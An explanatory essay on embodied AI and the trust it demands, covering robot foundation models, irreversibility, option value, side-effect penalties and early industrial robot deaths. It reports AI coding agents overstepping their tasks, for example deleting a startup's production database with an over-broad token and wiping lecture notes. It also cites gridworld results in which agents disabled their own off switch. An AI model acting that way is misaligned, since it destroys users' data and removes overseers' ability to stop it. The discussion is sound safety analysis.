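# AI in Control of Physical Machines and the Trust It Demands

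## AI that acts through machines

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine, in a loop that continues as long as the machine runs. Examples include a self-driving taxi and a robot arm that picks parcels out of a bin. Unlike a chatbot, such systems have actuators, which are devices such as motors, valves, brakes and pumps that turn a signal into a physical effect. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, gives lay readers a shorter definition, "AI that can do something physical".

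The idea of AI that acts through machines is not new. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of the risks and the policies that bear on them, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede that the term "embodied AI" serves partly to market recent work as something other than ordinary robotics. They place embodied AI in the overlap between two older technologies, industrial robots, many of which have little autonomy, and software agents, which have some autonomy but no bodies.

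People often claim that putting an AI system in charge of a machine demands more trust than giving it work that stays inside a computer. This may be right, but it combines several ideas that need separate treatment. They are easier to separate once we look at what happens between an instruction and a movement.

### From a command to a motor current

Someone might tell a two-armed robot to clear a table, a job that roboticists, like restaurants, call bussing. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence whose training data include this task, with dishes going into one bin and trash into another.

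The robot carries up to four cameras, one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. Software shrinks each picture to 448 by 448 pixels and adds as many as six earlier frames, taken a second apart, to give the model a record of what just happened. The model also receives the current angles of the robot's joints. A separate high-level model turns the broad command into a written instruction for the next small job, such as "pick up the plate". An image generator can add a picture of what each camera should show after that job.

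All this goes into a network of about five billion parameters. Four billion of them belong to a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text to connect the two. Another 860 million form an "action expert", which produces movements by a method called flow matching. In training, the method takes a recorded movement *A* and blends it with random noise *ε* in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

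*A*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *tA*

The network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. In operation, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions to a movement that suits the scene. π0.7 does this in five steps.

The model outputs a "chunk" of 50 future actions, each a set of target positions. Most of the company's robots run at 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 actions before a new chunk replaces the rest, and it keeps moving while the model computes. Ai and colleagues train the model for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. So the arm may be acting on pictures half a second old or older.

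The model specifies where a joint should be, and a much simpler piece of software, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, works out how hard to push. In textbook form:

torque = *K*p × (target angle − measured angle) − *K*d × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion so the joint does not overshoot. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the drive electronics convert the required torque into a current. The current turns the joint, and the plate leaves the table. Sensors on the joint send the new angle to the controller, the cameras send new images to the model, and the cycle starts again.

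There are thus two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is fast and uses only joint angles. The outer loop is slower and uses images, but these give only an estimate of the scene because sensors drift and objects block the view, as the forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* points out. If a hand moves between the gripper and the plate, the basic PD rule does not account for it. Designers can add a layer that checks for collisions, but they do not always do so. *π0.5* (2025), the predecessor that Physical Intelligence tried out in three real homes, sent its targets to the research robots' PD controllers with no further trajectory planning or collision detection.

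π0.7 is a robot foundation model: a large model, trained on broad data, that turns instructions and camera images into robot actions across many tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use the term as a synonym for a "generalist robot policy". They trained theirs on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Other developers have settled on much the same interface. *Rho* (2026) also takes in camera views, an instruction and the robot's state, and puts out chunks of actions with up to 32 numbers at each step, enough to describe one arm or several. Size varies far more. π0 had 3.3 billion parameters in 2024, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) reaches 552 billion.

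### Programmed paths and generated ones

A conventional industrial robot could also clear a table, but only if someone had fixed the position of every plate. An engineer programs a path and the arm repeats it, so if a plate shifts by the width of a hand, the gripper misses it. This rigidity also makes it easy to protect people from the machine. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) observes that industrial safety standards grew from the premise that anyone who can map an arm's path can limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire.

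A robot foundation model has no such path to map. When told to clean up a spill in the kitchen (Barez's example), it generates a plan for that kitchen and that spill. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that classical robot safety often assumes constraints that engineers can define beforehand and then leave unchanged. Li and colleagues distinguish automation, which follows set sequences in structured places, from autonomy, which involves decisions that depend on context.

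Many machines fall between these poles, often with separate modules for perception, planning and control, some learned from data and others written by hand. Both Li and colleagues and PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of a new research group, describe a move away from such pipelines towards single large models. Li and colleagues add that these end-to-end models are harder for engineers to interpret, and so need more validation and testing afterwards.

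### What is in use in late 2026

Robotaxis are the clearest case of embodied AI operating at scale among the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened in three more cities on 1 September 2026, bringing its commercial driverless service to 13 US metropolitan areas by the count in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the end of October, the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five markets where it already ran driverless service (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

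Mobile robots carry goods through warehouses, and adaptive arms work in factories. Automated laboratories are in the same category, although their "body" may be a bench of pumps, heaters and pipetting arms controlled by software.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. In 2026, one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. The 2025 result was over two and a half hours. Barez cautions that the course was pre-mapped and that the robot had its own lane and a support crew following behind. The run is good evidence about motors and balance, but little evidence of how such a machine would behave in a crowded kitchen.

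### Hazard, harm and three ways to fail

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot arm in motion or a kettle of boiling water. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The kettle is the same hazard on a locked shelf as in a robot's moving gripper, but the risk is much higher in the gripper.

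Two further terms come from the debate about AI. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers, its operators or the people affected would reject. Trust demanded, also called the alignment bar, is how sure people must be that a system will behave acceptably before they give it a task. It depends on the task and its setting. The same robot running the same software needs little trust to stack plastic cups in an empty room, but much more to carry hot soup past a toddler. Trust demanded is separate from how much confidence the system has earned and how much its users feel.

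A table-clearing robot may hurt someone because a component fails, such as a joint sensor that slips or a worn brake that lets the arm drop. It may also misjudge the scene even though every part works. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has not worked out that the glass will slide. Or a capable system may pursue the wrong end. Perlo and colleagues list all of these as causes of accidental harm, alongside badly specified goals, but the remedies differ. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails and fit a second one, and they can look for misjudgements by testing in more rooms with more objects. Greater skill is no reassurance when a system pursues the wrong end, because it makes the system better at reaching that end.

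An experiment by Ai and colleagues is a harmless, small-scale example of the wrong-end case. They asked robots to do the bussing task in reverse, putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Models trained only on the ordinary version often do the usual task despite the instruction. Such a robot has no broken part and may recognise every plate, but it competently does something nobody asked for. This could also be called a misjudgement of the instruction, as the border between the two failures is blurred. π0.7 followed the reversed instruction much better than its predecessors, so it will put good dishes in the trash when told to. A robot that obeys its operator may still produce a result that other people affected by it would not accept.

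Deliberate misuse cuts across these distinctions, since an attacker can deceive a sensor or talk a model into an aim that its developers forbade. Perlo and colleagues treat it separately. Their taxonomy has four branches, of which only the first is about bodily injury:

- Physical risks comprise purposeful harm and accidental harm.
- Informational risks comprise loss of privacy, which grows when cameras and microphones can move about a home, and misinformation, which robots inherit from the language models inside them.
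- Economic risks comprise the displacement of manual labour, inequality between those who own robots and those who do not, and the concentration of power in the owners' hands.
- Social risks comprise discrimination, unclear liability, opaque decisions and unhealthy attachment to machines, along with wider changes to how people live and work.

Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of powerful software-only AI. They also find that existing policy is strongest on physical and informational risks and thin on economic and social ones. The argument for treating machine control as special therefore rests mainly on physical risks, where regulators already have the most to build on, although Perlo and colleagues consider the current rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient.

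### The central claim

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Physical effects are fast, so a person often cannot notice an error and step in before the harm occurs.
2. Physical effects are hard to undo.
3. Physical effects reach people who did not agree to the risk.
4. The faster, the less reversible and the less voluntary the harm that a task could cause, the surer one must be of a system before giving it the task.
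5. Control of machines therefore demands stronger assurance than work confined to software.

Parts of the argument appear in several works. Perlo and colleagues hold that embodied systems can "more easily cause immediate physical damage" than virtual ones, and that a biased peacekeeping robot, unlike a biased program, could irreversibly injure a passer-by. Li and colleagues conclude that deployment calls for "a higher standard of assurance" because errors in a vehicle or robot can have immediate physical consequences. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also stress irreversibility in *Beyond alignment*, an article in *Science Robotics*. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), their university's account of the article, co-author Vijay Kumar contrasts online guardrails with actions that have "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects".

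The third premise gets the least explicit defence, but robotaxis illustrate it well, because a passenger has chosen the ride while a cyclist in the next lane has not. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, so everyone they put at risk on those miles is outside the car. European drone rules make a similar distinction by restricting flights over groups of people "uninvolved" in the operation.

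Robey and colleagues also argue that a robot needs a different kind of assurance from a chatbot, one that takes account of its surroundings. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a request for bomb instructions whoever asks. But a request to pour hot water may read the same whether the water would go safely into a mug or burn someone's hand. Robots could need this different kind of assurance even if they required no more trust than software.

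It would count against the central claim if software-only actions were often just as fast, as permanent and as likely to affect people without their consent, because these traits would then not distinguish machines from software. Li and colleagues compare a dangerous robot with a poor software recommendation, and Barez compares it with a typo or an invented fact. A comparison with a program that has authority over hospital records or bank transfers would be a harder test. The claim would also weaken if many physical tasks turned out to be slow, gentle or easy to reverse, because "control of machines" would then be too broad a category for a single standard.

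Another objection is that, even if all three premises about physical effects are true, the danger of a task does not determine how much the AI must be trusted. Engineers can limit a machine's mass, speed and reach by means independent of the model. Barez, a co-author of the papers by Perlo and colleagues and by Robey and colleagues, wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. If such measures work, the whole system still needs strong assurance, but less of it has to come from confidence in the model. And if a software-only system can cause physical effects anyway, by instructing people or by reaching machines over a network, the absence of a directly attached actuator is a poor guide to how much trust its work demands.

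## Irreversibility and physical embodiment compared

The central claim rests on physical effects being fast, permanent and dangerous to bystanders. Some software actions also have these traits, and many robot movements lack them, so it is an open question whether an action demands more trust because it is physical or because it has these traits.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group called Convergent Robotics, link irreversibility to physical embodiment. They consider the most dangerous property of physical AI to be its direct interaction with the environment, which "often makes the consequences of their actions irreversible". The word "often" allows for exceptions, and studying those exceptions is the best way to find out whether irreversibility or embodiment is the property that matters.

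### What it means to undo an action

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense in the time available. Reversibility therefore depends partly on circumstances. A surgeon may be able to reattach a severed finger within hours but not a week later, and a deleted file can be recovered only if a copy survives. People also use "undo" loosely to mean restoring a state, making up for a loss or stopping a mistake in time.

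A deleted file can be restored if an earlier version was saved. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes, and went to lunch. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. Baude recovered every file from Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*.

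Compensation, such as money for an injured hand, gives a person something else of value but does not restore what was lost. Redoing lost work is similar because it produces a replacement, not the original. In 2026, the Swedish reality series *The Challenge Sverige* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. Hundreds of people must now edit it again from the raw footage, and the planned November premiere has slipped to 2027. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* relays anonymous claims that an agent deleted the files, while the broadcaster blames human factors and a failed backup but has not ruled out AI.

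If an error is caught before it takes effect, nothing has to be restored or compensated for. This requires a delay between command and effect, and a person or program able to spot the error during that delay. Faster execution shortens the delay. An outgoing email held in a queue for thirty seconds is easy to recall during that time but impossible to recall afterwards.

Operators can best test whether they can restore something by restoring it before they need to. Developer Alexey Grigorev had counted on database snapshots as his backups. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran a command that destroyed the setup of two websites, including the snapshots and a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon's support staff helped to get the data back within about a day, according to *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* in Tom's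 Hardware. Grigorev now plans to run trial restorations periodically.

### Four cases

When a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, the action is physical, but a second trip reverses it if nothing broke. An industrial arm can crush a worker's hand, and the worker may have a fraction of a second to pull it away. Surgery may later restore some movement and an insurer may pay for lost earnings, but nobody can return the hand to its former state.

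In software, when an agent garbles a paragraph in a versioned file, one click restores the earlier version. But emailing patient records to a stranger is permanent, because no command can remove them from the stranger's memory or from any copies the stranger has made. Deleting a database that nobody backed up is also permanent.

Most people would want to be much surer of the system before risking the hand or the patients' records than before risking the box or the file. That ranking follows how permanent and severe the harm would be, and whether those exposed agreed to the risk. The patients, like a passer-by near a robot, never did. Whether the action is physical does not predict the ranking.

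### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

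In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the customer's account, far more than the task needed. It used the token to send one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the host instructions, and the API carried out the command immediately. The episode took nine seconds. The customer's backups were on the same volume and were deleted too.

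Railway's web dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API did not. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the same command deletes immediately and permanently. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had a usable backup, but it was three months old. He began rebuilding the missing bookings with his customers from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

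On 27 April, two days after Crane made the story public, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, so a copy had existed all along, even though the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer. Jacobs's description of a permanent loss was out of date within days.

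The recovery also depended on the kind of deletion. A reply in another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, explains that Railway could use a snapshot because the agent had removed an entire volume rather than erasing tables inside a database. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a user called denseflux reports that an agent connected a new program to the live database and overwrote it. The user had no backup, and Railway's support bot replied that the company does not restore data after such actions.

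The PocketOS incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can do seemingly permanent damage in seconds, but weaker evidence that such damage is permanent. Although the data was recovered, Crane and the rental firms lost hours to emergency work. Railway has since applied the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to API deletions.

### A rough sum

A simple formula helps to separate the ingredients:

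unrecovered loss = chance of error × size of loss × share not restored

The chance is per task and includes only errors that get past any checks and take effect. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Chance of error | Size of loss | Share not restored | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong edit to a versioned file | 0.01 | $10,000 | 0.05 | $5 |
| Arm crushes a hand | 0.0001 | $1 million | 1 | $100 |
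| Leak of private records | 0.0001 | $1 million | 1 | $100 |

The arm makes a harmful error a hundred times less often than the file editor, but its expected loss is twenty times greater. The leak has the same figures as the arm, so its expected loss is the same. A misplaced box with the file editor's figures would have the file editor's expected loss of $5. The formula has no term for embodiment, so whether an action is physical makes no difference to the expected loss when the other terms are equal.

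Rearranging the formula gives a measure of the trust a task demands. If an operator will accept an expected loss of $5 per task, the highest acceptable chance of error is $5 divided by the product of the loss and the share of it not restored. That is 1 in 100 for the file and 1 in 200,000 for the arm and the leak, so the AI in either of those cases must be 2,000 times as reliable as the one editing the file.

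The formula assigns a value to the loss of a hand, which many people would refuse to do. It also counts a loss equally whether it falls on the operator who profits from the task or on someone who never heard of it. A society may well want to give the second kind of loss extra weight, but that weight would apply to patients whose records leak as well as to cyclists beside a robotaxi. The formula also has no separate term for speed, which raises the chance of error by leaving less time to catch one.

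### Why embodiment may still matter

Whether an action is physical stops mattering to a risk calculation only once someone has estimated the inputs, and those estimates are harder to get for physical actions. Software acts on an environment that people built out of data, so engineers can copy the system exactly, run a command on the copy and check the result. They can also hold a command until a person approves it, because a network request can wait, and they can log each transaction and reverse it later.

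Engineers can treat these safeguards as guarantees in software, but their physical counterparts are only approximate. Nobody can pause a falling load while a supervisor decides what to do, and a moving arm needs time and distance to stop. A simulated kitchen resembles a real one but doesn't match its friction, lighting or clutter. A robot's log contains only what its sensors and software registered, so it may show an empty gripper when the gripper was holding a cup. Rollback means sending a machine to put things back, using the same fallible perception that may have caused the mistake.

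Alt and colleagues argue that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots already in use may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how fast anyone can correct a fault. Permanent network connections would help, but they create security and privacy problems.

Uncertainty of this kind raises the expected loss even though the formula has no term for it. Suppose simulation puts the arm's chance of a harmful error at 0.0001, but there is an even chance that the true figure is ten times higher. The average is then 0.00055, which raises the expected loss from $100 to $550. An operator who cannot narrow that range has reason to demand more evidence about the robot than about a program with the same estimated chance of error and a reliable test copy.

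This is a real advantage for software, but it applies only to systems the operator controls. A company can roll back its own database but not a customer's inbox. Railway ran into this limit six months after the PocketOS deletion. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe an October attack in which an intruder obtained and decrypted customers' variables, the settings where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. The theft affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A 48-hour undo window does not help against such theft. Customers can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but this does not reverse anything the thief has already done with it, and a stolen medical history cannot be replaced.

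Software safeguards inside the operator's own systems are dependable only if someone has set them up properly. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5 and the database tool Prisma. Prisma compares versions of a database using a disposable "shadow" copy, which it wipes first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow copy, so the practice of testing on a copy contributed to the loss. All 22 tables were affected, and two disappeared entirely. Much of the content was recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

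It is hard to say how often software agents take irreversible steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending a message, by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and privacy limits prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data. The sample also overrepresents long coding jobs with many file edits that tend to be easy to reverse, so the share could be higher in other kinds of work.

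In the same study, Claude rated groups of similar actions for risk from 1 to 10. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Building hidden routes for stealing access keys averaged 6.0, though Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest actions were tests. A model's ratings are weak evidence of actual danger, but Claude did not rate physical work as uniquely risky.

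Embodiment is a useful warning sign because human bodies cannot be restored from a backup, bystanders are hard to keep out of a kitchen or a street, and the numbers are uncertain. It works less well as a criterion, because it would call for more caution with a slow robot moving boxes in an empty room than with an agent permitted to email a hospital's records.

### The value of keeping a choice open

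Economists showed in 1974 why an irreversible step calls for extra caution even when its average payoff looks good. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it, and Claude Henry, working separately, called the same basic result the "irreversibility effect". Preserving the area today leaves open the choice to develop it next year, while developing it rules out preservation later. If useful information may arrive in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value or, for this version of the idea, quasi-option value.

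An agent tidying up cloud storage faces the same choice on a small scale. Suppose that deleting an old volume saves $100, but there is a 10% chance that the company needs the data, in which case deletion costs it $800. Deleting the volume now has an expected value of $100 − 0.1 × $800 = $20, so it is better than never deleting it. But if an engineer can say tomorrow whether anyone needs the volume, and keeping it until then costs $1, waiting is worth 0.9 × $100 − $1 = $89, because the agent will delete the volume only if nobody needs it. The $69 difference comes from being able to use the engineer's answer, and it exists even if the agent has no dislike of risk.

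If the agent could delete the volume now and restore it tomorrow without losing anything, waiting would lose most of its advantage. A delay before final deletion is useful for this reason. It lets the agent continue working while someone else still has time to object, though it helps little if nobody checks during those 48 hours.

Option value favours the action that leaves more worthwhile choices open, and this reasoning applies to machines too. A table-clearing robot that cannot tell whether an object is a keepsake or rubbish can set it aside for its owner, whereas putting it in the waste compactor would be irreversible. But sometimes keeping options open requires acting at once. If a pan of oil is burning, the fire gets worse while a robot waits for advice, and by the time the advice comes it may be too late to save the kitchen.

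### Training agents to prefer reversible actions

Researchers have tried to build this preference into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies (rules for choosing actions) together. One performs the task, and the other resets the scene for the next attempt. The reset policy also learns to estimate its chance of success. When that estimate drops too low, the system aborts the task before it enters a state it could not return from.

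In their experiments this greatly reduced the number of resets that people had to carry out by hand, and it could reduce irreversible mistakes, though not eliminate them. It also has a conceptual flaw, since some good actions are irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs for an omelette. An absolute ban on irreversible steps would save the vase and forbid the omelette. They instead subtract a penalty from the task reward:

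total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*

*r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the agent has changed the world from a baseline, and *β* sets how much that change matters. A suitable *β* lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette but deters it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

The difficulty lies in defining *d*. Krakovna and colleagues start with reachability, *R*(*x*; *y*), which is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state *x* to state *y* and 0 if it cannot, with values in between for uncertain or, in some versions, slow routes. The obvious penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), where *s* is the current state and *s*′ the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after one broken vase the next ninety-nine cost nothing. Relative reachability counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

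*d* = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

In a world containing only two vases, each either whole or broken, an agent can break vases but not mend them. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four possible states. The penalty is the fraction of states it can no longer reach, which is 2/4, or 0.5, after it breaks one vase and 3/4, or 0.75, after it breaks both. Breaking the second vase therefore adds only half as much to the penalty as breaking the first. With more vases, each break adds half as much as the one before, so counting lost states is only a rough substitute for counting lost value.

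Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It uses goals instead of states, measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to score well on each of a set of possible reward functions. Breaking a vase lowers the score the agent can get on any goal that needs a vase. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring new abilities.

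The choice of baseline can also make an agent behave badly. Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of these two penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would change the world irreversibly by eating it. This problem went away when the baseline was what would have happened had the agent done nothing. But with that baseline, an agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step alone avoided both faults.

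In a further test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable reward disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. An agent that prefers to keep options open can therefore also prefer to keep itself running, which its operators may not want.

The exact version of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it needs the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator to compute the baseline. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) avoids listing states. It uses experience to learn a quantity that rises when a step is hard to reverse, and penalises such steps. But this quantity is an estimate, and it may be wrong when a robot meets objects unlike any in its experience.

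Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a machine in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving, and the method was supposed to work without a separate rule for every task.

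## Keeping people and robots apart

Engineers have long used powerful factory robots without putting much trust in their programs. They rely on separation, which means arranging the workplace so that nobody can reach a robot while it moves. A bad program can then ruin parts or wreck the robot, but it cannot crush a person. A fence keeps people out of the robot's work envelope, the region its moving parts can reach.

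The fence must be high and strong enough to keep people and the robot apart, and its gate must stay shut while the robot has power. An inspector can check this without reading the robot's software. A fence therefore protects people equally well from a robot run by a foundation model and from an arm that repeats one path, provided neither can throw anything over it. People mainly have to trust the barrier and anyone who might have a reason to pass it.

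### Three early deaths

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, died on 25 January 1979 at the company's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Litton Systems had built an automated storage system there, in which one-ton robots fetched castings from racks. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says that a robot's arm hit Williams in the head and killed him instantly. The robot kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him, according to Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023).

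Accounts differ on why Williams was in the racks. The museum says he was retrieving a part because the machine was too slow. Sullivan, a judge in a 1987 appeal, wrote that Williams had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction, and dated the death a day later than the museum does. In both versions, he went in because the machine was not working properly.

Williams's family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury awarded them $10 million. Litton settled for less and tried to recover the money from Ford. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) records that Litton asserted Ford had agreed to keep employees out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses, so it did not have to decide whether Ford had kept its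 promise.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a malfunctioning robot. He jumped over the barrier around the robot instead of opening it, which would have shut off the robot's power. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. Other workers did not know how to stop it. The plant later removed the robot and put up fences as tall as a man around the two remaining robots.

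The third accident happened on 21 July 1984 at a die-casting company in Michigan. Researchers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated it, and *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) gives the fullest account. The robot took castings from one machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. Its safeguards included two horizontal rails and a gate with an interlock, a device that stops a machine when someone opens its guard. But the rails left unguarded gaps of 32 and 19 inches.

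The operator, a 34-year-old with 15 years' experience, climbed the rails or walked through a gap, perhaps to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole" meant to restrict stray movements of the arm. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its programmed motion was incomplete. A worker at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Colleagues could not free the operator with the robot's hand-held programming unit, and the director of manufacturing then freed him with a unit from another robot. The operator died five days later.

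The operator had finished the manufacturer's training course, which warned against entering the envelope, three weeks before the accident. Colleagues considered him very skilled, and he had nicknamed the robot "Robby". Sanderson and colleagues suggest that his own behaviour may have been the major factor in his death. That explanation is weak, because a worker could walk through a 32-inch gap and he was trapped against a safety device. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) also cites the weak rail and the pole, a hazard that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to recognise.

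CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, called the 1984 death the first documented robot-related death in the United States "based on information available to NIOSH", although Williams had died five years earlier. NIOSH had learned of the 1984 death because a county coroner voluntarily reported it to a federal programme on deaths involving products, which shared work-related cases with the institute. NIOSH would not have learned of a lawsuit in a Michigan court that way. The machine that killed Williams may also not have seemed to qualify as a robot. It was built only to fetch castings from racks, and Sanderson and colleagues quote an industry definition of a robot as a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator". Layne, a NIOSH researcher, now dates the first US death to 1979 and describes the 1984 case as the first that the institute's fatality programme investigated.

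### Fences, gates and padlocks

After the 1984 death, the die-casting company replaced its rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. Sanderson and colleagues recommended that other companies enclose robots completely, fit interlocked gates and put control panels outside the envelope. They advised against safety poles and considered chains, ropes, railings and painted lines only warnings, suggesting a six-foot fence where the hazard was greater. Robots that give off toxic fumes or liquids might need a sealed enclosure instead.

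A fence cannot protect a mechanic who has to touch the robot, so the mechanic cuts off the robot's energy. In lockout, the mechanic disconnects the electricity, releases any stored pressure and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can restore the power. Tagout uses a warning tag instead of a padlock.

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a general lockout/tagout rule in 1989. Paraventi (2019), in *OSHA in the age of robotics*, explains that the rule requires employers to control all energy sources during servicing and does not accept control circuits as isolation. An ordinary stop button is part of a control circuit, so it works only if the rest of the circuit works. A robot without energy cannot move, whatever its program commands. Lockout also protects against other people's mistakes. In one of four deaths in Japan described by Sanderson and colleagues, a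 worker started a welding robot while someone else was still within its reach.

The US standard for industrial robots, R15.06, introduced a structured hazard assessment in its 1999 edition and matched the international standard ISO 10218 in its 2012 edition (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*). In 2019 OSHA asked for comments on whether its lockout rule should change, because control circuits may have become safer and more people now work close to robots.

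### Forty-one deaths

Layne searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a US database that draws on death certificates, news reports and official investigations. It has no separate code for robots, so he looked for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton" in the written descriptions, then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. A fatal fall during robot maintenance would count, but not a death whose description mentioned a robot only as part of the victim's regular duties. He confirmed 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017.

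| What the description recorded | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 | 83% |
| Mobile robot | 7 | 17% |
| Robot struck the worker while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Maintenance on the robot | 24 | 59% |
| Robotic cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases that specify the task, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share of deaths during maintenance may be higher than 59%, because some descriptions give little detail. The recorded share rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but this may only mean that the descriptions became more detailed. Layne also believes he may have missed some deaths because he did not search for words such as "manipulator".

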